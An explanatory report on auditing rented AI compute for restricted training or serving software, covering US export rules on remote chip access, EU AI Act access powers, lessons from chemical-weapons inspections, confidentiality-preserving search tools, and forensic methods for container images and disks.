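# How auditors verify restricted AI software on third-party compute

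## What restricted AI software is and who has to look for it

Software for training or serving AI models is restricted when a law, licence, contract or agreement limits its possession or use. Checking for it is awkward because AI developers rent many of the machines they use, so an auditor often has to look on third-party compute, meaning machines that belong to neither the auditor nor the party that set the restriction. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 800 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to a customer. A software company believes the customer is using a training program that the company licensed to a different firm, and it sends an outside auditor to check whether the program is on the machines.

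### The software and the parties

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training software sets the weights. It runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, calculates a small change to each weight that would reduce the error, applies the changes, and repeats this with the next batch. When training uses hundreds of chips, each chip handles a share of the examples or a part of the model, so the software also has to merge their partial results and keep the chips synchronized. It periodically saves a copy of the weights to disk.

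Serving software loads trained weights into the chips' memory and uses them to answer requests, without changing them. One serving program can load many different models, and a file of weights does nothing until a program loads it, so this report does not count weights as software. Weights can still be restricted separately, and an auditor who finds them learns something about the purpose of the software found with them.

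Several parties stand between the auditor and the disks. The owner bought the chips and may be only a leasing or investment company. The operator, such as a cloud provider, runs the machines. The tenant rents them and decides what software goes on them. In the Malaysian case, the operator knows how many chips the tenant has and how much power they draw, but perhaps very little about the tenant's files. The tenant knows what the files are but has the most to lose from answering the auditor honestly. Another party may also be involved, since a tenant can resell its capacity or train a model for another company.

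### Present, run, unauthorised

The software company may ask auditors to show that the program is present on the machines, that somebody ran it there, or that the run was unauthorised, and each finding needs its own evidence.

Suppose the auditor searches the tenant's storage and finds a container image, a packaged file system from which a program starts. One file inside has the same hash as the software company's own copy. (A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes when the file changes.) The match is very good proof that the file is present, but it doesn't show that anyone started the program. An engineer may have copied a whole folder of old images without opening many of them. To show that the program ran, the auditor needs something a run leaves behind, such as a job record, a live process or a dated series of saved weights.

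Even if the auditor also finds a record of a nine-day job on 512 of the chips, the tenant may still have done nothing wrong. It could be a subsidiary of the firm that holds the licence, or a contractor doing that firm's training, and the licence may allow either. The auditor has to check the licence and the company register to find out, because a search of the machines won't show whether the licence covers the tenant.

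The findings also don't always build on one another in that order. Records can still prove that a program ran, even if someone deleted it long ago. How much the auditor has to prove depends on the wording of the restriction. If a licence forbids even holding a copy, the copy's presence is a breach and the auditor doesn't have to prove anything more.

### Licences, contracts and export lists

A software licence can limit a program to one company, one site, a number of machines or a purpose. Contracts between operator and tenant can add further limits. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises data centres to obtain statements from customers about their intended use, including model training. It also recommends contract terms that prohibit use or resale by companies from restricted countries, with rights to audit,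 suspend and terminate. Such terms both restrict use and give someone a right to check compliance, but they bind only those who signed them. The software company in the Malaysian case had signed nothing with either the operator or the tenant.

Governments restrict some AI software through export controls, which list goods, software and technology that may not leave the country, or in some cases change hands abroad, without a licence. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes two main ways these lists can cover AI software. An entry may describe the software directly by technical parameters, or the software may be "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of another listed item. "Technology", which covers technical information and could include training data and trained models, is controlled only where it is "required" for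 a listed item to reach its controlled performance. Catch-all controls also apply to unlisted software bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

Software in the public domain, or on general retail sale without restrictions, is usually exempt, partly because a licence requirement works by stopping transfers, which is hard to do when anyone can download the program. Brockmann notes that developers usually publish and widely share the basic learning algorithms, which have so many uses that they would mostly fail the "required" test even when the finished model is controlled. In his view, controlling every widely applicable model or data set would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

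For an auditor, this rules out most of the software on a typical AI machine. PyTorch, an open-source library that much training software is built on, will be on almost any such machine, and its presence is no sign of an export violation. The remaining code is proprietary or purpose-built, and the tests for whether it is restricted are loose. SIPRI points out that states differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed", so two competent auditors could agree on what every file contains and still disagree on whether the software is restricted. Software transfers are also much harder for authorities to detect than shipments of goods, so Brockmann expects enforcement to rely on specialised audits with digital forensics.

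### The US rule of 19 November 2026

The most recent control in this area leaves software mostly aside and goes after the machines. Its official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau, BIS for short, administers export controls within the US Commerce Department. It issued the text as an interim final rule, which took effect on publication while the public could still send comments. (Following an executive order, BIS writes "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence".)

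The rule was written because Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, could apparently rent time on them in a third country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of such chips as demand in China fell.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for a covered company. A company is covered if it has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country on the US arms-embargo list (Country Group D:5), which includes China, Russia and Iran. The National Law Review interprets the text as excluding data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them.

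TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure of a chip's peak speed that also counts the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

The factor of two is there because a multiply-accumulate consists of a multiplication and an addition. An H100 working with eight-bit numbers comes to 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. The National Law Review worked out how many of each common chip it takes to pass the threshold:

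| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Press reports gave similar figures for the threshold. TechCrunch estimated it at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* put it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The 800 H100s in Malaysia add up to roughly 12.7 million, just over the threshold. Splitting them between two sites would not necessarily bring them under it, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share work as one system, even if the link is only digital. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced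 AI Chips* (2026) called the threshold notably low. An earlier US rule would have let a company export more than twice as much without a licence.

The words "to or for" widen the control. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS means to include a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a covered company, takes part in that training, or provides models to it. So the tenant in Malaysia could be a Singaporean firm with no Chinese shareholders and still bring the data centre under the rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already in place can need a new authorisation if the use of their capacity changes. The same program could run on the same chips lawfully one month and unlawfully the next, with no change to anything on the disks, because the finished model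 now goes to a different company.

The industry has to do much of the looking. A chip supplier must obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough evidence, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Because these checks are mainly about ownership, they would catch a Chinese subsidiary more easily than they would catch the Singaporean firm with a Chinese client.

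#### The exception for recommender systems

The rule restricts access to computing power and names no AI program, but what the machines run still matters because of one exception. No licence is needed if the covered company gets computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", the kind of tool shops and social media companies use to choose what to show a user. According to The Legal 500, the tool must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, based on user behaviour, transaction history or item attributes. A system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, and neither does one that incorporates a model for doing so. Anyone who relies on the exception must report to BIS the company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed.

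The word "exclusively" makes this claim hard to verify. Finding a recommender on the machines shows very little, because the tenant must use that capacity for nothing else. A single model that writes product descriptions would make the claim false. Developers build recommenders and chatbots with many of the same public libraries, so program names are a poor guide, and the auditor would have to establish what each model does.

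It is also unclear how far existing arrangements can use the exception. Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its summary that the licence requirement will not apply to commercial recommender systems. However, Katten found a passage in the preamble that allows operators serving such systems to continue for 90 days, after which they need a licence. It advised clients to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

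#### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule's licence requirement applies to the chips, and it treats switching them from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, even if they never move. BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a covered company was the purchaser or used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

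BIS used to advise the opposite about cloud services. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity is not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it thought it needed new legislation. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, had told Congress that the existing physical controls do not apply to remote access.

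The claim about 2023 looks like the weaker half of the BIS position, since companies had published guidance pointing the other way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "contestable". The new control at least rests on a public text, though a court might still doubt that an operator who moves nothing has transferred anything. If a court struck the control down, an auditor's findings that a program was present and that it ran would still hold, but the finding that the run was unauthorised would not, unless a contract or another law supported it.

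### Whether any rule names AI software

No US export control in force after 19 November 2026 appears to restrict an AI training or serving program by name, though other countries' lists and other branches of US law could differ. The November rule does cover software "associated" with the listed chips and servers, but that category is defined by its connection to hardware.

The closest thing to a control on AI models themselves is no longer in force. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that this control was based on size, applying to models whose training took 10^26 operations or more. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the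 November rule removed the weights control and most of the rest, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. A BIS policy statement, also from May 2025, was based on use instead. It treated supplying chips or services to train models for companies from arms-embargoed countries as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

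Export law describes restricted software in terms such as "specially designed" or "exclusively used", and somebody has to turn that description into features a search can find before an auditor can look for it. An auditor who arrives with a list of program names and versions is therefore most likely working from a licence or a contract.

### A proposed limit on training itself

Proposed international agreements, none of which is in force, would add a third kind of restriction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted one intended to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI. States that joined would limit the total number of operations in an AI training run and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. They could check each other's compliance in several ways, including challenge inspections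 of suspected sites.

The US threshold measures how fast a group of chips can work, while MIRI's limit applies to the total work that goes into one model. A cluster exactly at the US threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, doing eight-bit arithmetic at its theoretical peak, performs 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate it would need a little over two years to reach the 10^26 operations of the old weights control, and longer in practice, since no real cluster runs at its peak all the time. An auditor under the US rule has to find out how much capacity a company received and for whom. Under MIRI's agreement, the auditor would have to find out how long a run lasted and whether it continued an earlier one, perhaps on other machines. The tenant's nationality would hardly matter.

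In both cases, the presence of a training program is weak evidence of a violation, since a run within the limit and a run beyond it can use the same code. The research prohibition would be even harder to audit. A forbidden experiment might need only a few chips and some public libraries, so its size would not set it apart, and the auditor would have to understand what the researchers were trying to learn.

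## Setting the audit question and securing access

The software company in the Malaysian case would probably start by asking its auditor, "Is this customer using our training program?" No search could answer that question as worded, because "using" might mean keeping a copy or running one, "our program" might mean the current version or any version since the first, and the tenant may rent machines elsewhere. If the auditor found nothing after a week, the company could object that the auditor hadn't searched the right machines, and the tenant could claim that the audit had cleared everything it does.

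### From a restriction to a testable question

Before anyone touches a machine, the auditor and the client have to agree on the software, the versions, the machines, the period and the claim they want to prove. Suppose the company has released versions 4.0 to 4.6 of its program, and the tenant's rental began on 1 March 2026. H100s usually come eight to a server, so the 800 chips sit in about 100 servers. A question that evidence could answer would then be:

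> Between 1 March and 31 August 2026, did anyone start any version of the program from 4.0 to 4.6, or a modified copy of one, on any of the 100 servers that the operator assigned to this tenant?

This question covers only whether the software ran during a given period. The auditor must ask separately whether a copy is on the servers or their attached storage on the day of the search. The search does not cover authorisation. The auditor also needs a standard for what counts as "a modified copy", because two programs can share a little code or nearly all of it, and must update the reference list as new versions appear.

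Chemical-weapons inspectors have worked from written questions for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans these weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to ordinary chemical plants to check that nobody is making them. According to the UK government's guide for inspected firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), inspectors carry a mandate that names the site, the aims of the inspection and the equipment they may use. They usually aim to check that the plant's declared figures are consistent, that it has no undeclared chemicals from the most dangerous class, and that nobody is diverting listed chemicals to a prohibited purpose. The rules also set how far back inspectors check records, which is three calendar years at plants handling the more dangerous chemicals and one year at the others.

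OPCW inspectors record an "uncertainty" when missing records or lack of access prevents them from checking a declaration, and other countries take it as a sign that the inspected country is not complying. The parties to an AI audit need to agree on a similar category in advance. Otherwise, a tenant who deleted the job records would get the same result as one who never ran the program.

### Three ways to define the target

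The question above defines its target by identity, as one particular program and copies of it. This definition requires the least work from the operator, who only has to let the search run, because the auditor brings the reference list. It misses every program that isn't on the list, including a rival product that does the same work. That hardly matters in a licence dispute, since the software company has no claim over a rival's product, but it would make the audit nearly useless under a treaty that limits training, because the tenant could switch programs. The OPCW's chemists have the same difficulty. Their reference database holds data on more than 5,000 compounds, but the OPCW Laboratory warns that it may lack the chemical that a particular plant is making.

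A definition by function covers any program that trains a model beyond a set limit, whatever its name. Chemical-weapons law uses a similar approach. *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Blum and Mamidanna, 2014) points out that one entry in the treaty's lists covers an infinite number of chemicals because it describes a whole family. A chemist can tell from a molecule whether it belongs to the family, but an auditor can't tell the size of a training run from a program's code, so the operator has to measure and record every large run.

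A limit on training can also miss what it was meant to catch. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, lists several ways this could happen. A developer could spread one run over several firms or countries. Better training methods could produce a more capable model from a run that stays within the limit. Reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Daley still defends the limit as a near-term target because a large run needs chips, power and coordination that are hard to hide. He doesn't expect it to stay useful forever.

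Under a definition by permission, anything not on an approved list counts as a violation. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, suggested something similar for military drones, with the approved code hashed so that inspectors can check later that nobody has altered it. An approved list can catch a program that the auditor has never heard of. But someone has to approve each program and each update, and engineers on a research cluster may change their training code several times a day, so most alarms would come from harmless changes. The list also has to include the small scripts that people write every day, because an approved general tool such as the Python interpreter will run any script it receives. Someone can also use an approved program for a forbidden job.

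The wording of the recommender exception in the US chip rule describes a function, but the exception is a permission target because the auditor has to account for every program on the machines. Accounting for every program is realistic for a cluster that serves one product and changes slowly. For the 800 chips in Malaysia, where the tenant presumably experiments all the time, the software company needs only the identity definition, which is also the only one it could easily afford to have audited.

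### Who can see what

Parties with different interests each hold part of the evidence. The table covers the case where the tenant rents whole servers and installs its own software. On a managed service, the operator also runs the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to chips), so it sees much more.

| Evidence | Tenant | Operator | Chip maker | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | All its own | Stored data, unless the tenant encrypts it and keeps the keys | Nothing | Whatever the tenant or operator opens up |
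| Running processes | All its own | Usually nothing inside a rented server | Nothing | A live view, if the tenant provides a login |
| Job records | Full scheduler logs | Rental and billing records | Nothing | Copies, which their keeper may have edited |
| Telemetry | Chip load and memory use | Power, cooling and hardware faults | Fault reports, or more if the owner installs the maker's monitoring software | Copies, or readings from the auditor's own meters |
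| Network traffic | Contents and destinations | Volumes and destinations; contents only if unencrypted | Nothing | Copies, or readings from the auditor's own monitors |

The operator's measurements are harder for the tenant to falsify than job records, but they don't show which program ran. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors could verify energy use and communication patterns over time, but not the computation inside the chips. In the Malaysian case, the operator might be able to show that 512 chips ran under heavy load for nine days. Identifying the program would require the tenant's files and job records.

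An auditor who wants to prove that a run took place needs access from both the tenant and the operator. The tenant's job records identify the program, and the operator's power readings show whether the dates and chip counts in those records are plausible.

### Where access comes from

The cheapest way to get access is through a contract, if there is one. The software company's licence is with another firm. An audit clause in that licence would let the company inspect the firm's records, but not the tenant's servers. Those records may be worth reading first because they could show how the program got out. The operator may have a right to audit the tenant, as Katten recommends, but it has no duty to do so for a stranger's benefit. If the operator and the tenant both refuse access, the company has to go to court. Courts in common-law countries, including Malaysia, can order a search for evidence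 that a defendant might otherwise destroy, but the applicant needs a strong case before the search begins.

#### What the European Commission can demand

Regulators can get much more access. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting largely through its AI Office, the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has already requested is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may then request access through an API (a channel through which programs send requests to the model) or other technical means, "including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A provider that refuses can be fined, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does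 the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that incomplete or misleading answers to the earlier information request can also bring a fine.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect in August 2026, makes the access broader than the Act's wording suggests. That access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs. The European Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

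The Commission's power of access would be little use to the software company. The Commission holds it for the purposes of the AI Act, so it can't use it to enforce a private licence, and the power would apply to the tenant in Malaysia only if the tenant offered a general-purpose model in the EU. The duty to give access falls on the model's provider. A cloud company that merely hosts the model has no such duty under these articles, so a provider on rented machines would need a contract that allows it to admit the Commission.

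It is less clear whether "source code" includes the training software. The regulation entitles the Commission to all the elements of the model that it needs for the evaluation, and a provider could argue that the training software is not an element of the model. The Commission would presumably reply that it needs to see the software to assess how the model was made. No court seems to have ruled on this.

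#### Treaty inspections

A treaty binds states, so a country needs a national law before inspectors can enter a company's premises. In Britain, that law is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The UK government warns companies that they can be prosecuted for giving inspectors too little access or keeping inadequate records.

The strongest right of access under the Chemical Weapons Convention is the challenge inspection. Any member state can request one at any site in another member state, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice, and the inspectors may work there for up to 84 hours. No state has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a post published by Uppsala University, argue that this is because states don't use such rights when a great power backs the violator. They propose that unusual patterns of computing should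 trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would keep the challenge inspection and add routine sources of evidence, such as measurements from the chips and cloud usage logs tied to verified customer identities.

Twelve hours would also be more than enough time to delete a program from a data centre, though it is very little time to dismantle and clean a chemical plant. An auditor who has to give notice should therefore first ask the operator to preserve its logs and storage backups, which the tenant may not be able to access.

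### Confidentiality as a design choice

The tenant has legitimate reasons to resist a search. Its disks may hold unreleased models, clients' data and training methods that a competitor would pay for, and in this case the party paying the auditor sells training software. The parties can agree beforehand on how much the auditor will see, and chemical inspectors have tried several ways of limiting what an inspector sees.

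#### A tool that reports only matches

The inspectors' main instrument separates a chemical mixture into its components and records a pattern of masses for each one. An analyst with the full results can identify the components, including trade secrets unrelated to weapons. NIST, the US standards institute, recounts that this was a critical issue in getting the United States and many other countries to accept the treaty. Starting in 1995, NIST researcher Steve Stein developed AMDIS, software that compares each component with a library of weapons-related chemicals and reports only the matches.

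The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin from the same bureau that now controls AI chips, explains how sample analysis works at American plants. Inspectors and officials negotiate which chemicals the analysis may cover before anyone takes a sample. The software counts a compound as identified if it matches the library by more than 80%, and displays only the compound being searched for.

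A search for AI software could work in much the same way. A program compares each file on the tenant's disks with the reference list and outputs only the matches, so the auditor never sees the names or contents of the other files. The method also protects the software company, because a reference list made of hashes doesn't reveal its source code to the tenant.

The drawback is that the auditor can't see near misses. McGuire and Martin's *A Data Analysis Routine to Protect Confidential Information During GC-MS Analysis* describes an early version of the idea at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with a library of about 70 patterns. In one test it correctly identified the nerve agent VX on soil. In another, on a liquid spiked with three compounds related to nerve agents, an ordinary analysis found all three and the masked version reported none. The analyst couldn't see the background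 noise to subtract it, and the noise pushed the compounds below the required match of 0.75. They appeared only when the team lowered the requirement to 0.15, which inspectors could not do in a real inspection.

This was unfinished software, and AMDIS is better at picking faint chemicals out of a complex mixture. But the weakness partly remains, since the OPCW Laboratory still cautions that the restricted mode some companies insist on may prevent chemists from fully characterising a sample. A file search that compares hashes is even less tolerant of changes, because one changed character prevents a match. The sensible precaution is to plant a few altered copies of the program on a test machine before the audit and see whether the tool finds them. The auditor can then report how often the tool fails along with the audit result.

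Both sides also have to trust the tool. The UK and Norway faced this problem when they worked on an "information barrier" for inspecting nuclear warheads. A paper for the NPT Review Conference (2010) describes the barrier as a device that takes a measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a pass or a fail. The UK government adds that inspectors and hosts must both approve the equipment, and that it must be incapable of collecting anything sensitive. For a file search, this would mean letting the tenant's engineers read the tool's code and run it on a machine with no outside connection.

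#### Inspection on site

The auditor can also agree not to remove anything from the site. After an OPCW inspection in Britain, officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking any documents without the plant's consent. During the visit, a company may cover unrelated equipment, log off unrelated computers, or let inspectors choose a few filing cabinets to open instead of opening them all. The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine concealment makes inspectors suspicious.

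Mittelsteadt's proposal divides a system into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. Inspectors would assume that a closed zone contains AI until someone proves otherwise. An auditor in Malaysia doesn't have to make that assumption, but should at least list every excluded folder as unsearched. If the tenant closes off 40 of the 100 servers, a clean result applies only to the other 60.

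Erasing everything makes it hard to settle a later dispute. Chemical inspectors avoid this problem by dividing each sample into eight parts, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Two are analyzed on site, four are reserved for outside laboratories, one stays with the host government, and one is held jointly by the hosts and inspectors. An auditor could do the same more cheaply with a sealed copy of the disks, which the two sides can open only together and only if someone contests the result.

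#### A neutral examiner

A third party could see everything and report only the answer. The European Commission regulation has fairly detailed rules for the outside experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with the provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months. The expert must keep business secrets confidential, and the provider can object to the choice of expert.

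Finding such people may be the harder part. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI developers at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. Anyone who can understand the tenant's training code could probably earn more by working for the tenant or one of its competitors, which makes it hard to hire auditors and keep them neutral. Rival states may not find anyone they both trust. For that case, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

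### Whether more assurance costs more secrets

Daley thinks safeguards like these can slow the underlying problem but not remove it. He begins with the test-ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three. Each inspection would have given more assurance but also another chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

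He expects the difficulty to reinforce itself in AI. To check the size of a training run, inspectors may need to know how many chips a country has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used, which also reveals how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. The inspected side therefore restricts the data, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and renews the fear of spying. Better analysis can worsen the problem because it extracts more secrets from the same data.

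Part of the argument comes from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Missile silos are separate from civilian industry and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI clusters between the two, because they are large and visible but the same chips may serve a shop, a laboratory and an army. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring reveals less about other activities.

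The history of chemical inspections partly supports Daley. The Livermore test clearly shows secrecy producing doubt, since the masked tool missed compounds that an ordinary analysis found. But Daley also says that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement, and the opposite seems to have happened with AMDIS. NIST says AMDIS helped satisfy American requirements for signing the treaty. NIST built AMDIS and may overrate its importance, but the treaty did enter into force and inspectors did adopt the software.

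AMDIS had the advantage of looking for items on a list, and so does a search for one training program. The software company's auditor could learn little more than whether the program is there, provided the list stays short and the searches few. If the auditor could add common libraries to the list or repeat the search every week, the matches would gradually reveal how the tenant works. Checking a limit on training reveals more, because it exposes the size and timing of each run, which a competitor would like to know. Checking against an approved list reveals the most, since the tenant has to submit everything it wants to run. Daley's loop is therefore a serious problem for a treaty on training but a fairly small one for a licence audit, where a judge can also decide what proof is enough and stop either side from raising the standard again.

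Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is to make the answer about compliance separable from everything else and to let the inspected party verify what the inspectors collected and kept. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says it doesn't show that filterability would work against a hostile state.

The EU has partly taken the opposite approach. Its July regulation lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This is reasonable, because a provider who could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them, but it also leaves the provider without its own record of what the evaluators looked at. A log that a neutral party keeps sealed until the evaluation ends would address both concerns,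 and the regulation doesn't appear to rule it out.

If visits are intrusive, inspectors might prefer to monitor remotely. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre. Inspectors working for an international institution used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors the parties sent to check each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with visits as a backup.

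The comparison shows an association in a fairly small set of treaties, analysed during a two-day research event. It doesn't show that remote monitoring caught more violations. Remote monitoring isn't necessarily less intrusive either, as a camera that never switches off may record more than a visitor sees in four days. Money and time are a likely reason for the difference. The International Atomic Energy Agency can install cameras and seals at a nuclear site because it will be responsible for that site for decades. The software company's auditor will probably visit the data centre in Malaysia once, and has to work with whatever the operator's own meters recorded before then.

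## Searching machines for the software and its remains

An auditor who gets only one visit has to save evidence before studying it, because a restart clears a server's memory and many logs expire on a schedule. A sensible order is to preserve the evidence, list the machines and the places where they store images, examine the stored files, examine the running programs, and finally look for residue, the traces that remain after someone stops or removes the software. The auditor should copy memory first, even if nobody reads the copy until much later.

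### Preserving the evidence

The auditor asks the operator to preserve its logs and backups, and asks the tenant to suspend automatic deletions, including those of old images and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during a training run). Neither party has to reveal anything yet, so even a tenant who intends to fight the audit can reasonably agree.

Copying disks and memory requires the tenant's permission and an administrator's login. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) studied three programs that run language models on a personal computer. Murtuza hashed every disk copy and key file, checked the hashes again during the analysis, and logged everyone who handled the evidence. Auditors can use the same routine in a data centre. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the copy since the auditor made it, but not whether the tenant changed anything on the machine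 before then.

The auditor could not copy all the memory in the Malaysian case. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of its own memory, so the 800 chips hold 64 terabytes, in addition to the servers' main memory. The auditor would have to choose a few servers without the tenant's help, copy their memory, and take only disk snapshots of the rest. The tenant has good reasons to want a small sample, because capture tools can disturb a live server and the memory of a serving program contains its users' questions.

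Part of the work can happen before the visit. Murtuza copied the disk of a clean machine, installed a program and some models, then copied the disk again and compared the two copies to see which files the installation had created. The software company could do the same with versions 4.0 to 4.6 of its training program, and copy the disk a third time after removing the program. The auditor would then arrive with a list of the folders, logs and leftovers that each version creates, as well as the hashes.

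### Stored images and disks

The operator's records list the 100 servers. The tenant has to provide read access to the image stores, which are usually a registry, where engineers upload finished images, and a cache on each server, which holds the images that server has fetched. Aikido's *Kubernetes In-Cluster Image Scanning*, the manual for a commercial scanner, describes a tool that searches the caches first and checks the registry only for images it cannot find there. That saves bandwidth, but an auditor should search both, because the registry may hold images that no server has used for months, and a cache may still hold images deleted from the registry. A cached copy also suggests that someone wanted to start the image on that server, although some clusters fetch images in advance.

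The auditor has to search each image layer by layer, because deleted files can remain in the lower layers. Each build step adds a layer on top of the earlier ones, and a step that deletes a file only adds a marker that hides it. A scanner that checks only the file system visible to a running program misses these hidden files. Each layer has its own hash, so the auditor can search a layer just once even if hundreds of images share it.

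The auditor compares files on the servers' disks and shared storage with the reference list to find exact copies. The auditor also reads the package records, such as the list Python's installer writes of the files it installed, usually with a hash for each. These checks require read access to the tenant's storage, and the keys if the tenant encrypts it, though the tenant may insist on a tool that reports only matches.

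A model's file format can help identify the software that serves it. Red Hat's *[Discovery] AI Workload Discovery and Classification*, a planning document for a security product, lists 25 formats for stored models. Some belong to one family of programs, such as Nvidia's TensorRT engine files, while others load in almost any program. llama.cpp and many programs based on it use the GGUF format. Murtuza recommends searching the whole disk for the marker at the start of every GGUF file, because this finds models outside the usual folders. The search finds only model files, so the auditor would have to look for the program separately.

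### Bills of materials

Opening every image takes time, and the tenant may already have an inventory. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, with details such as their versions and suppliers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), most cybersecurity programmes start by identifying components, and people increasingly apply the idea to AI. The machine-learning version, called an ML-BOM or AIBOM, also lists models and can include the data and training settings behind them. Red Hat notes that CycloneDX, an open standard for these lists, gives a model the component type "machine-learning-model". The rival standard SPDX 3.0 has a roughly equivalent entry, but a reader has to trace the dependencies to tell a model from an agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks).

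A tenant could hand over the bills of materials for 400 images without opening any of the images, and the auditor could compare the names and versions with the reference list in minutes, but the tenant wrote those bills. *AIBoMGen* (2026) makes the general point that such lists cannot support compliance unless something guarantees their integrity and authenticity. It proposes a training platform that generates the bill itself, as a neutral observer during the run. That could help with future runs on such a platform, but it can't produce a trustworthy bill for a run that finished in April.

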